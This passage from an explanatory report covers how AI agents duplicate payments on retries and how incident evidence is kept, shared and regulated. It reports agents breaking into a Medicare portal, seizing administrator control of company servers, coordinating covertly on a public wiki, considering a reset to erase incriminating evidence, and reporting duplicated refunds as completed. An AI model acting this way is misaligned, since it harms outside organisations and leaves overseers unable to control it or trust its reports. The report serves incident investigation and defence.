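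The obvious precaution is to check whether a call took effect before retrying it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment returned a server error after it had gone through. In one run, the agent looked at its payments, found the $200 and moved on. In the other, it paid the first coworker again, which left too little in the account for the last payment, so it charged that one to the user's card. Both runs met all eleven requirements of the task's evaluator, and only a separate check for mishandled faults flagged the double payment.

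Checking would also have worked at E6, because the payment had gone through 22 seconds earlier. It fails in the third row of the table, and Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this without a limit on how long a request may take. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first request has failed, which means it must send a second request in that time. If the first request is instead stuck and will go through after an hour, every check in those ten minutes returns the same answer as if it had failed. The agent therefore sends the second request, and the customer receives $160. An agent that waits longer before retrying makes the same mistake if the first request is delayed for long enough.

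Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li's delayed requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. For the refund, the procedure has six steps.

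1. The harness creates a key for this refund, such as R-7f3a.
2. It saves the key in the event record.
3. It sends the refund request with the key.
4. The payment service finds no earlier request with that key, so it stores the key, makes the payment and keeps the result.
5. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the request again with the same key.
6. The service finds the key and returns the first result without paying again.

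The harness has to save the idempotency key before it sends the request. If it sent the request first and crashed before saving the key, it would restart without the key, create a new one and pay twice.

| Event | What happens with a key | Total the customer has received |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | The harness sends a refund of $80 with key R-7f3a, and the service pays | $80 |
| E5 | The harness reports a timeout | $80 |
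| E6 | The model asks again, and the harness sends the same key | $80 |
| E7 | The service returns the result of the first payment | $80 |
| E8 | The model tells the customer that $80 was refunded, which is now true | $80 |

Most of the protection depends on how the service carries out step 4. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the service stores the identifier and makes the change in a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. If a second request arrives before the transaction finishes, it waits. If the first request succeeds, the second receives the first request's receipt. If the first fails, the second may go ahead.

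*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a weaker design that checks only for finished payments. Suppose the first refund request was still in progress at 14:02:34, when the second arrived with the same key. The service would find no finished payment under R-7f3a and pay. It would pay again when the first request completed, because it checks the key only when a request arrives. The customer would receive $160 even though the harness had acted correctly.

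Keys also work only under certain conditions. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. It returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same details, and rejects the request when the details differ. Services may also delete keys after a time, which Liu and colleagues assume to be 24 hours in their tests. After that, the same key would no longer justify a retry.

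### When the model writes the retry

In an ordinary program, the code that sent the first request usually sends the retry too, so it can reuse the same key. The model generated the second refund request at E6 as new text, and nothing guarantees that it matched the first.

| Event | Order | Amount | Reason given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 4417 | 80 | "Customer requested refund" |
| E6 | 4417 | 80.00 | "Retrying refund after timeout" |

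If the harness calculates the key as a hash of the arguments, the two requests in this invented example would have different keys, because the reason changed and the amount has two extra digits. The service would pay both. Creating a new key for every tool call wouldn't prevent the second payment either, even if the model repeated the request word for word, because E6 is a separate tool call.

Leaving the key to the model works better than one might expect. When Li gave every write an optional key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault. In the delayed-request tests, agents repeated a write with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The duplicates came from two other kinds of repeat. Of the 56 repeats in which the first attempt had no key, 68% duplicated the write. So did both repeats in which the model had made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the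 old one.

Other text in the model's input can also lead it to the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out call with a valid key, plus one line mentioning a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the line described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 cases, Luna retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The study used four invented tasks and turned the models' reasoning off, so the rates may not carry over to deployed agents. Still, it suggests that an investigator who finds the wrong key in a request should search the assembled input for its source.

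The remaining option, which Li recommends, is for the harness to assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies. The harness then has to decide whether two requests are for the same intended action.

Suppose order 4417 contained two chairs at $80 each, and the customer returns one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Both refunds are due. If the harness builds its key from the order and the amount, the second request has the same key as the first. The payment service returns the first request's success result, and the agent tells the customer that the second $80 is on its way, but no money moves. The transcript would look as convincing as the one in the original case, but the customer would receive too little money instead of too much.

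Including an identifier for the customer's message in the key would let the second refund through. But if a customer waiting for the first refund writes "Where is my money?" and the agent issues another refund, the new message produces a new key and the customer is paid twice. A rule based on the text alone can't distinguish these cases, so the harness may need to ask the customer or an employee whether the second refund is a duplicate. Li's tests don't measure how often such a rule would block a legitimate repeat, because every task requires each action to happen exactly once.

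### How often agents act twice

Li's September 2026 study covers nine models and 25,930 simulated runs. For five of the models, the table gives the share of runs with a duplicate after different faults.

| Model | A check would show what happened | Request still in progress | Network delivered the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
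| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The newest models have nearly solved the first problem because they check before repeating a write. The last column hardly varies because the agent receives an ordinary success message and has nothing to react to, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request could have helped. When every write accepted a key, the rate for requests still in progress fell from 61% to 9% across four models, and the rate for double delivery fell from 74% to 7%.

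These rates don't describe everyday use, because Li caused the faults deliberately and runs without a fault produced no duplicates. The task instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check would resolve and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

*UndoBench* (2026) also suggests that the problem should be fixed in the service. It tested agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 workflows with faults. The benchmark's recovery score was 33% when the client sent keys but only some of the services acted on them, and 97% when every service recognised repeats.

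The agents rarely report a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. An investigator should therefore expect a closing message like the one at E8 after a double payment.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The harness repeats failed calls automatically | It duplicates every write whose reply got lost |
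| The model checks before repeating | The first request may still be in progress, or the check may lag |
| The harness waits, then checks | Nobody may know how long is long enough |
| The agent asks a person | The person may be slow or may not answer |
| Key calculated from the arguments | A reworded retry counts as new, and an identical request that was intended counts as a repeat |
| New key for every tool call | Every retry by the model counts as new |
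| Key chosen by the model | The model may leave it out or change it |
| One key for each intended action | The harness may misjudge what was intended |

Automatic repetition by the harness did the most damage in Li's tests, cutting the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. This happened because the duplicate occurred before the model received any message.

Asking a person worked well when the person answered. When a service offered no way to check whether a write had gone through, the stronger models asked the simulated operator in 87% of runs with a fault and duplicated 13% of the writes. When they could check, they relied on the check instead and duplicated 28–31%. A safeguard can also lead a model to ask less and duplicate more. In one version of the harness, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any repeat. It then asked the operator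 in 3% of delayed-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

The per-action key is the best of these remedies because it fails least often and leaves evidence when it does, but it has no effect on services that ignore keys.

### Steps that run at least once

Duplicates can also arise below the agent, in the software that keeps long tasks running. A durable workflow system saves a program's progress after each step so that the program can resume after a crash. If the machine crashes after the payment service has paid but before the system has saved the step as finished, the saved progress on restart contains a step that began but has no result.

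The system can run the step again (at-least-once execution), which may perform it twice, or skip it (at-most-once execution), which may leave it undone. At-least-once execution is the usual choice for work that must not get lost, but it is safe only if each step is idempotent or carries a key that stays the same across attempts. The refund agent could therefore have made one correct request and still caused two payments.

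A stable key doesn't solve every problem with retries. *Permission to Retry* (2026) tested four retry policies on 42 event sequences, using the workflow system Temporal and the agent framework LangGraph. The results were identical on both.

| Policy | Sequences handled correctly | Successes reported | Completions that checks confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry using cached information | 30 of 42 | 27 | 15 |
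| Validate again, then retry | 36 of 42 | 21 | 15 |
| Retry with a stable key | 31 of 42 | 27 | 16 |
| Compare with a ledger | 42 of 42 | 21 | 21 |

The stable key led to 11 reported successes that the checks did not confirm. The ledger policy reported only successes that it could confirm and marked six outcomes "unknown". In an event record, "unknown" is more useful than a guess, because the investigator then knows which effects to look up elsewhere.

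### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects tools to models, lets a server attach hints to its tools. According to Li, these include whether a tool only reads, whether it is idempotent and whether it is destructive. A harness could use these hints to decide which calls to repeat, and a replay program could use them to decide which to let through.

The hints are advisory. Whoever runs the server supplies them, and a client cannot verify them from the hints alone. A tool marked as read-only might still write a log entry or send a notification, or do something worse if an attacker runs the server. An honest developer may also have overlooked an effect. Even a correct idempotency hint does not rule out the Oak Street problem.

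Warning the model directly also has limited value. When Li added an explicit warning to the description of every tool whose writes were not idempotent, the duplicate rate was 24%, compared with 22% without the warning. However, removing the descriptions' statements about lagging reads raised the rate to 34%. Li proposes that protocols such as MCP add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a way to look up the status of every write, and published limits on how long a request can stay in progress. Investigators could also check a timeout against the last two.

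The hints are still worth storing in the event record because they may explain why a harness repeated a call. If the server had marked the refund tool as idempotent, that error would be part of the cause of the double payment.

### Resets that restored memory but not the world

The container resets in the Hugging Face case restored the agents but not the message board. An agent could then find a reply to a question it had no memory of asking, or repeat work that others had already used.

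The agents noticed the resets early. On the morning of July 9, one asked on the board whether others had experienced a reset and what had triggered it. Agents began to copy their notes to the board, which the resets did not erase, so that the notes would survive. One agent later built a program that posted regular messages, so that the others could tell when a reset had occurred by when the messages stopped.

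Some agents also saw an advantage in the mismatch. One that had seen its calculated flag considered triggering a reset on purpose to get a transcript without that evidence. METR saw no sign that any agent succeeded in causing a reset. Another agent volunteered for an early experiment and never returned to the board.

The refund agent could have the same problem. If a fault returned it to its state just after E3, its input would again contain an order marked as not refunded. It would request the refund a third time, however carefully it read its own history. If the idempotency key were saved inside the restored environment, it would be lost and the harness would create a new one. The original key would still be available if it were saved outside that environment, or if the harness could recalculate it from the order and the customer's message.

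AgentRewind, the recovery system that takes workspace snapshots, can cause the same problem, because returning to an earlier point removes later outside calls from the agent's conversation without undoing them. Zhuang and colleagues have the agent carry forward a summary it wrote of the abandoned attempt. If that summary omits a payment, the agent may pay again.

### Matching attempts to effects

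Idempotency keys let an investigator match each attempt in the event record to an effect in the service's records, and then count both. In the original case, the investigator had to match them by time, which worked only because the two clocks agreed and the requests were far enough apart. When both sets of records include the keys, the investigator can use the counts to identify the likely fault.

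| Refunds the customer wanted | Attempts recorded | Different keys | Payments made | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The retry worked as intended |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | The model or harness treated the retry as a new refund |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | The service failed to recognise the repeat |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | The request arrived twice and the service ignored the key |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The key wrongly blocked a refund that was intended |

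The first and last rows differ only in what the customer wanted, which no key can show. The investigator has to read the messages.

This method works only if the record contains the key as the service received it. If the harness attaches keys after the model makes its request, the transcript won't contain them. The record must also include attempts that the harness made on its own, or the fourth row could describe an unrecorded retry instead of a double delivery.

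### No live writes in a replay

An investigative replay should never send a live write, even one that looks safe to repeat. Reusing the recorded key may not prevent a duplicate. If the payment service deletes keys after 24 hours and an investigator replays the refund a month later, the service will treat R-7f3a as new and send the customer another $80. The same request could also have a different effect by then, because the customer's account may have closed or changed hands, and the company may have recovered the extra payment.

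Wang and colleagues' live replay system, by contrast, repeats file writes because its purpose is to rerun routine jobs. It accepts a recording only if at least one step writes a file. Repeating the writes is reasonable for a half-hourly weather log, but it would be a serious mistake in an investigation.

The safest way to enforce the rule is to run the harness without working credentials or an outside connection, so that any call the playback program fails to intercept will fail. A list of permitted tools is weaker because it depends on someone having classified every call correctly. Isolating the harness also prevents live reads during the replay, and the agents' invented page names illustrate why that is necessary. If the investigator wants to know the order's current state, someone can look it up separately and record the answer with its date.

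To follow the agent past E6, the investigator needs a simulated payment service, which can also show what would have happened under other conditions. Liu and colleagues take a single decision by a model and work out its result in every state of the world that fits what the model was told. For the refund, this means sending the second request to three versions of the service: one that has already paid the first request, one that will never pay it, and one that is about to. The same three versions can test a proposed repair. A harness that sends the same key with both requests should leave the customer with $80 in all three.

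## Keeping the records and giving investigators access

An investigator can match the refund's idempotency keys to payments only if the payment service shares its records. In most incidents, several organisations hold parts of the evidence. Each deletes its part on its own schedule and may have reasons to keep outsiders from reading it.

### Who holds what

Suppose the refund agent works for a shop that rents the model from one company and makes payments through another.

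| Holder | What it has | What it can work out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model version, inputs and replies while it keeps them, raw reasoning | What the model received and requested |
| Shop (the deployer) | Assembled inputs, tool calls, permission decisions | Which requests the harness sent, and that the first timed out |
| Payment service (the tool operator) | Requests received, payments made | That one account requested two refunds and both paid |
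| Customer | Messages to the shop, a bank statement | That $160 arrived after a request for $80 |

None of the four alone can explain the double payment. The payment service cannot tell whether an agent, an employee or a faulty program sent the second request. The model provider can see that the model requested two refunds, but not whether the harness carried out either. The shop is best placed because its record connects the model's requests to the payments, but it may never have received the model's raw reasoning.

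People outside the run often have access to even fewer records. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, to pass answers and hacking tips to one another. A moderator noticed and began deleting the posts. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

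This was good evidence of what the agents did, but only circumstantial evidence of who they belonged to. Azure rents computers to many customers, and anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher". The first visits from OpenAI's own network came on June 21 and looked like a person browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day. That suggests somebody at OpenAI could stop the agents, but their ownership was settled only when the company acknowledged the episode in September.

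Many similar finds remain unattributed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. For most of the new sites, the volunteers can read what the agents posted but can't tell who was running them.

The records were also split in the Medicare case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had built the model and run the agent, so it could trace the run from the task to the break-in, including an earlier failed attempt to get data from another agency. Services Australia, which operates Medicare, had its own server logs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws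 on documents tabled in parliament, Services Australia's security staff used those logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described in its notice.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but the agency was right to check, because a company's account of its own agent should not be the only evidence. The agency could check only because OpenAI had told it where to look. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

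### How long it takes to notice an incident

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
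| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in UTC. The delay is therefore 84 days if it is counted from June 18 to September 10, as in some accounts.

A log is useful only if it is kept until someone has noticed the incident, told the other parties and started looking. In the Medicare case, these steps took 54, 29 and 5 days, or 88 days in total. A server that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the entries for the breach by July 19, more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had documented it. A 90-day limit would have kept them until September 17, but the agency's staff were still reviewing logs on September 18.

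Thirty days is a realistic limit, since OpenAI's developer documentation gave it in 2025 as the default maximum for keeping the inputs and outputs of model calls to check for abuse. Approved customers could arrange for the company to keep none, which is called zero data retention. A hospital or bank may have good reasons to want this, but it leaves the customer's own record as the only one. A deployer who stored nothing then cannot get a copy from the provider after an incident.

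Other delays in 2026 ranged from days to months. AISI's network alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action in its hacking exercise. The agents first wrote to DSEwiki on May 24, and the researchers published their report on September 4, 103 days later. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that dated back to April. The earliest case that OpenAI disclosed in September was from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The disclosure came about 11 months later, but the company may have known of the behaviour much sooner.

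These figures are a poor basis for choosing a retention period, because they include only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched through old runs after the Hugging Face attack. If it had started the search in December, it would have found the breach months later, and without a search it might never have found it.

Such a search also depends on old transcripts still existing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review covers around 50 petabytes, costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 GPUs. Few deployers could afford anything similar, so they have reason to keep fewer records and choose them carefully. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece argues that an agent that summarises public documents does not need the same records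 as one that can move money. A shop could keep full transcripts for a few months and a short entry for each payment, with its time, key, amount and permission decision, for several years.

Early notice helps more than any retention period, because an organisation that knows about an incident can stop deleting its own records. OpenAI held back notice because it wanted to establish more of the facts first. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

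### Stopping an incident without destroying the evidence

Responders to a break-in usually want to shut down the affected machines, wipe them and rebuild them. This stops the attacker but may also erase what the investigators need.

OpenAI faced this problem twice. On July 5, 2026, its responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, where they had built an earlier message board. The company took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then brought a rebuilt copy online early the next day. This order is sensible because taking a machine off the network and revoking credentials stops most of the harm without changing what is on the machine's disks.

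OpenAI says the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. The preserved storage should have kept a copy, but it would be useful only if someone read it. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The hacking exercises resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board running the next day.

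The second response, from July 19, was much larger. OpenAI terminated six groups of containers the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. It reimaged the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised, replacing everything on their disks with a clean copy. It also began to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

The report describes a controlled process "to preserve and remove" the files in the agents' outside storage account. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that led OpenAI to the connection between the two incidents, so deleting them before making copies could have destroyed its most important lead. The report's account of the response doesn't mention copies of the reimaged machines' disks or memory, although OpenAI may have made them. Memory is the easiest evidence to lose because it disappears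 when a program stops, so responders who can spare a few minutes should copy it before the disks.

Leaving evidence where it is can also be dangerous. On July 19, agents in a separate run found a signing key and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in parts of Artifactory that anyone could read. The new agents used them to make themselves administrators again. The safe course is to copy such material to a place no agent can reach and then delete the original.

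The evidence store also needs its own credentials. The agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including some from its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If a key stolen from the compromised system can open the evidence store, investigators have to ask whether anyone has altered the evidence in it.

The refund agent is much easier to stop. The shop can withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds and leave the harness, the settings and the record untouched. If the shop instead corrects the system prompt and overwrites the old version, the harm also stops, but investigators can no longer test whether the old prompt contributed to it.

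### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules on logs and incidents, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, even if another company made the underlying model.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
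| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Keeping logs for six months would have been more than long enough for the Medicare delay, but not for a case that surfaced after 11 months. Each company has to keep only the logs "under its control", so neither has to obtain the other's and the evidence stays split between them. Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks, but for most systems it does not list the fields they must contain, so a log could arguably comply without storing any assembled inputs. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was still a draft in 2025, should supply more detail.

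Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can send an incomplete first report, so the rule need not cause much delay. On a natural reading, it does not forbid emergency measures such as cutting off network access. The rule protects the AI system itself, but may not protect a server that an agent had broken into.

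None of the logging duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the rules would probably not cover an ordinary refund agent.

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU's July 2025 code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten, and to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The reports go to regulators, so the code alone would not have given Services Australia an earlier warning.

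In the United States, California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would be unlikely to qualify on that ground. The law's main record-keeping requirement is that developers who redact a published safety document must keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws concern incidents and safety documents more than the records of individual agent runs.

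Prosecutors can also order a company to keep evidence. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Such requests come after the event, so they cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted.

For many incidents, disclosure still depends on the company. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, is voluntary. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable, so the framework set no publication deadline for incidents like the one in Australia. Kwon told the hearing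 that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, but that promise does not cover publication.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. After the wiki episode, New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI's conduct proved that binding requirements were needed, according to Fortune (2026). A reporting duty would shorten the delay between discovery and notice, which was at least 29 days in the Medicare case. It would not shorten the longer delay before discovery unless it included a duty to look for incidents.

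### Access and confidentiality

Preserved evidence is of little use to outside investigators without access to it. METR's work at OpenAI is the most fully documented example of such access. OpenAI gave METR transcripts that included raw reasoning. Most had small gaps, but OpenAI said it had not redacted them, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data each time.

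OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The scope covered seven questions and excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

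The two sides agreed to open the report with a statement that, except where its text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers learn whether the people who saw the removed material thought it mattered. One marked redaction covers context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which an outsider would need to explain where the behaviour came from.

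METR explains in a footnote that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and it wants to reduce the disincentives to sharing information about incidents. It says that its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction were affected by knowing the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

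This is unusually candid, and it is also the best argument for the critics who want AI investigators to get the kind of access that air-accident investigators have. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without an airline's invitation, subpoena evidence, and decide what to examine and what to conclude. An airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the board takes custody. Before then, people may move the wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing the injured or protecting the public, and they should first record its position if possible. A similar rule for AI incidents would let responders disconnect a machine immediately but require them to copy it before wiping it.

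The aviation model also separates access from publication. Investigators can hear everything on a cockpit voice recording, but US law restricts its release, and the public receives only the relevant parts of a transcript. A limit on published reasoning can therefore be reasonable. But OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, set the limit of 30 passages, whereas in aviation the law and the board decide what is published.

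Legal powers alone would not make an investigator independent of the company. METR needed so much computing capacity to read the transcripts that OpenAI had raised its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. OpenAI also had to turn off filters that interfered with GPT-5.6 Sol's work on hacking material. A public investigator would need its own computers and a capable model without such filters, or would have to ask the company for both. Without such a body, METR probably had to choose between these terms and no outside report at all.

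Organisations affected by an incident may also want confidentiality. Eight days after OpenAI's email, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither organisation would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. His staff were still reviewing logs and repairing the software. Affected organisations may reasonably want time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but that justifies delaying publication briefly, not blocking it.

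### Personal data and secrets

The records most useful to investigators often contain information about people who had no part in the incident. The researchers who documented the wiki episode released a redacted version of their findings because the server logs exposed IP addresses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The same addresses connected the edits to Azure and the visits to OpenAI, so readers of a version without them have to trust the researchers' count.

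A company can redact when it records an event or when it releases the record. Redacting at the time of recording protects people better, because the company never stores the sensitive data, but any mistake is permanent. For example, a filter that removes anything resembling an account number might also remove the order number from the refund agent's record. Redacting on release keeps the evidence but leaves a store of personal data that someone has to guard. A company could reasonably remove the few things no investigator will need in readable form, such as passwords and full card numbers, when it records the event, and encrypt the rest.

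Replacing a value with its hash still allows entries to be matched, but it doesn't always hide the value. An address in the still common IPv4 format is a 32-bit number, so a computer can quickly hash all 4.3 billion or so possibilities and find the one that matches. The recorder should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number stored elsewhere. Two edits from the same address then still have the same hash, but someone without the key can't find the address by hashing every possibility.

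Credentials are different because they are usually long random strings that nobody could guess, so an ordinary hash is enough to hide them. With hashes, OpenAI and Hugging Face could still have found on July 20 that they had the same stolen credentials, without showing each other a working password. If OpenAI's copy of the files had contained "[removed]" in place of each secret, they would have had nothing to compare.

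Deletion requests are harder to reconcile with a record that nobody may alter. Suppose the customer with order 4417 asks the shop to erase their personal data, as EU law often allows. Removing the message at E1 would break the hash chain. The shop can avoid this if the recorder encrypts each customer's text with a separate key and calculates the chain over the encrypted text. The shop can then erase the data by destroying that customer's key. The chain still verifies, and an investigator can still see that a message arrived at E1 and two refund requests followed, but nobody can read the message. If the dispute over the $160 is still open, the shop should keep the key until it ends. EU law exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure.
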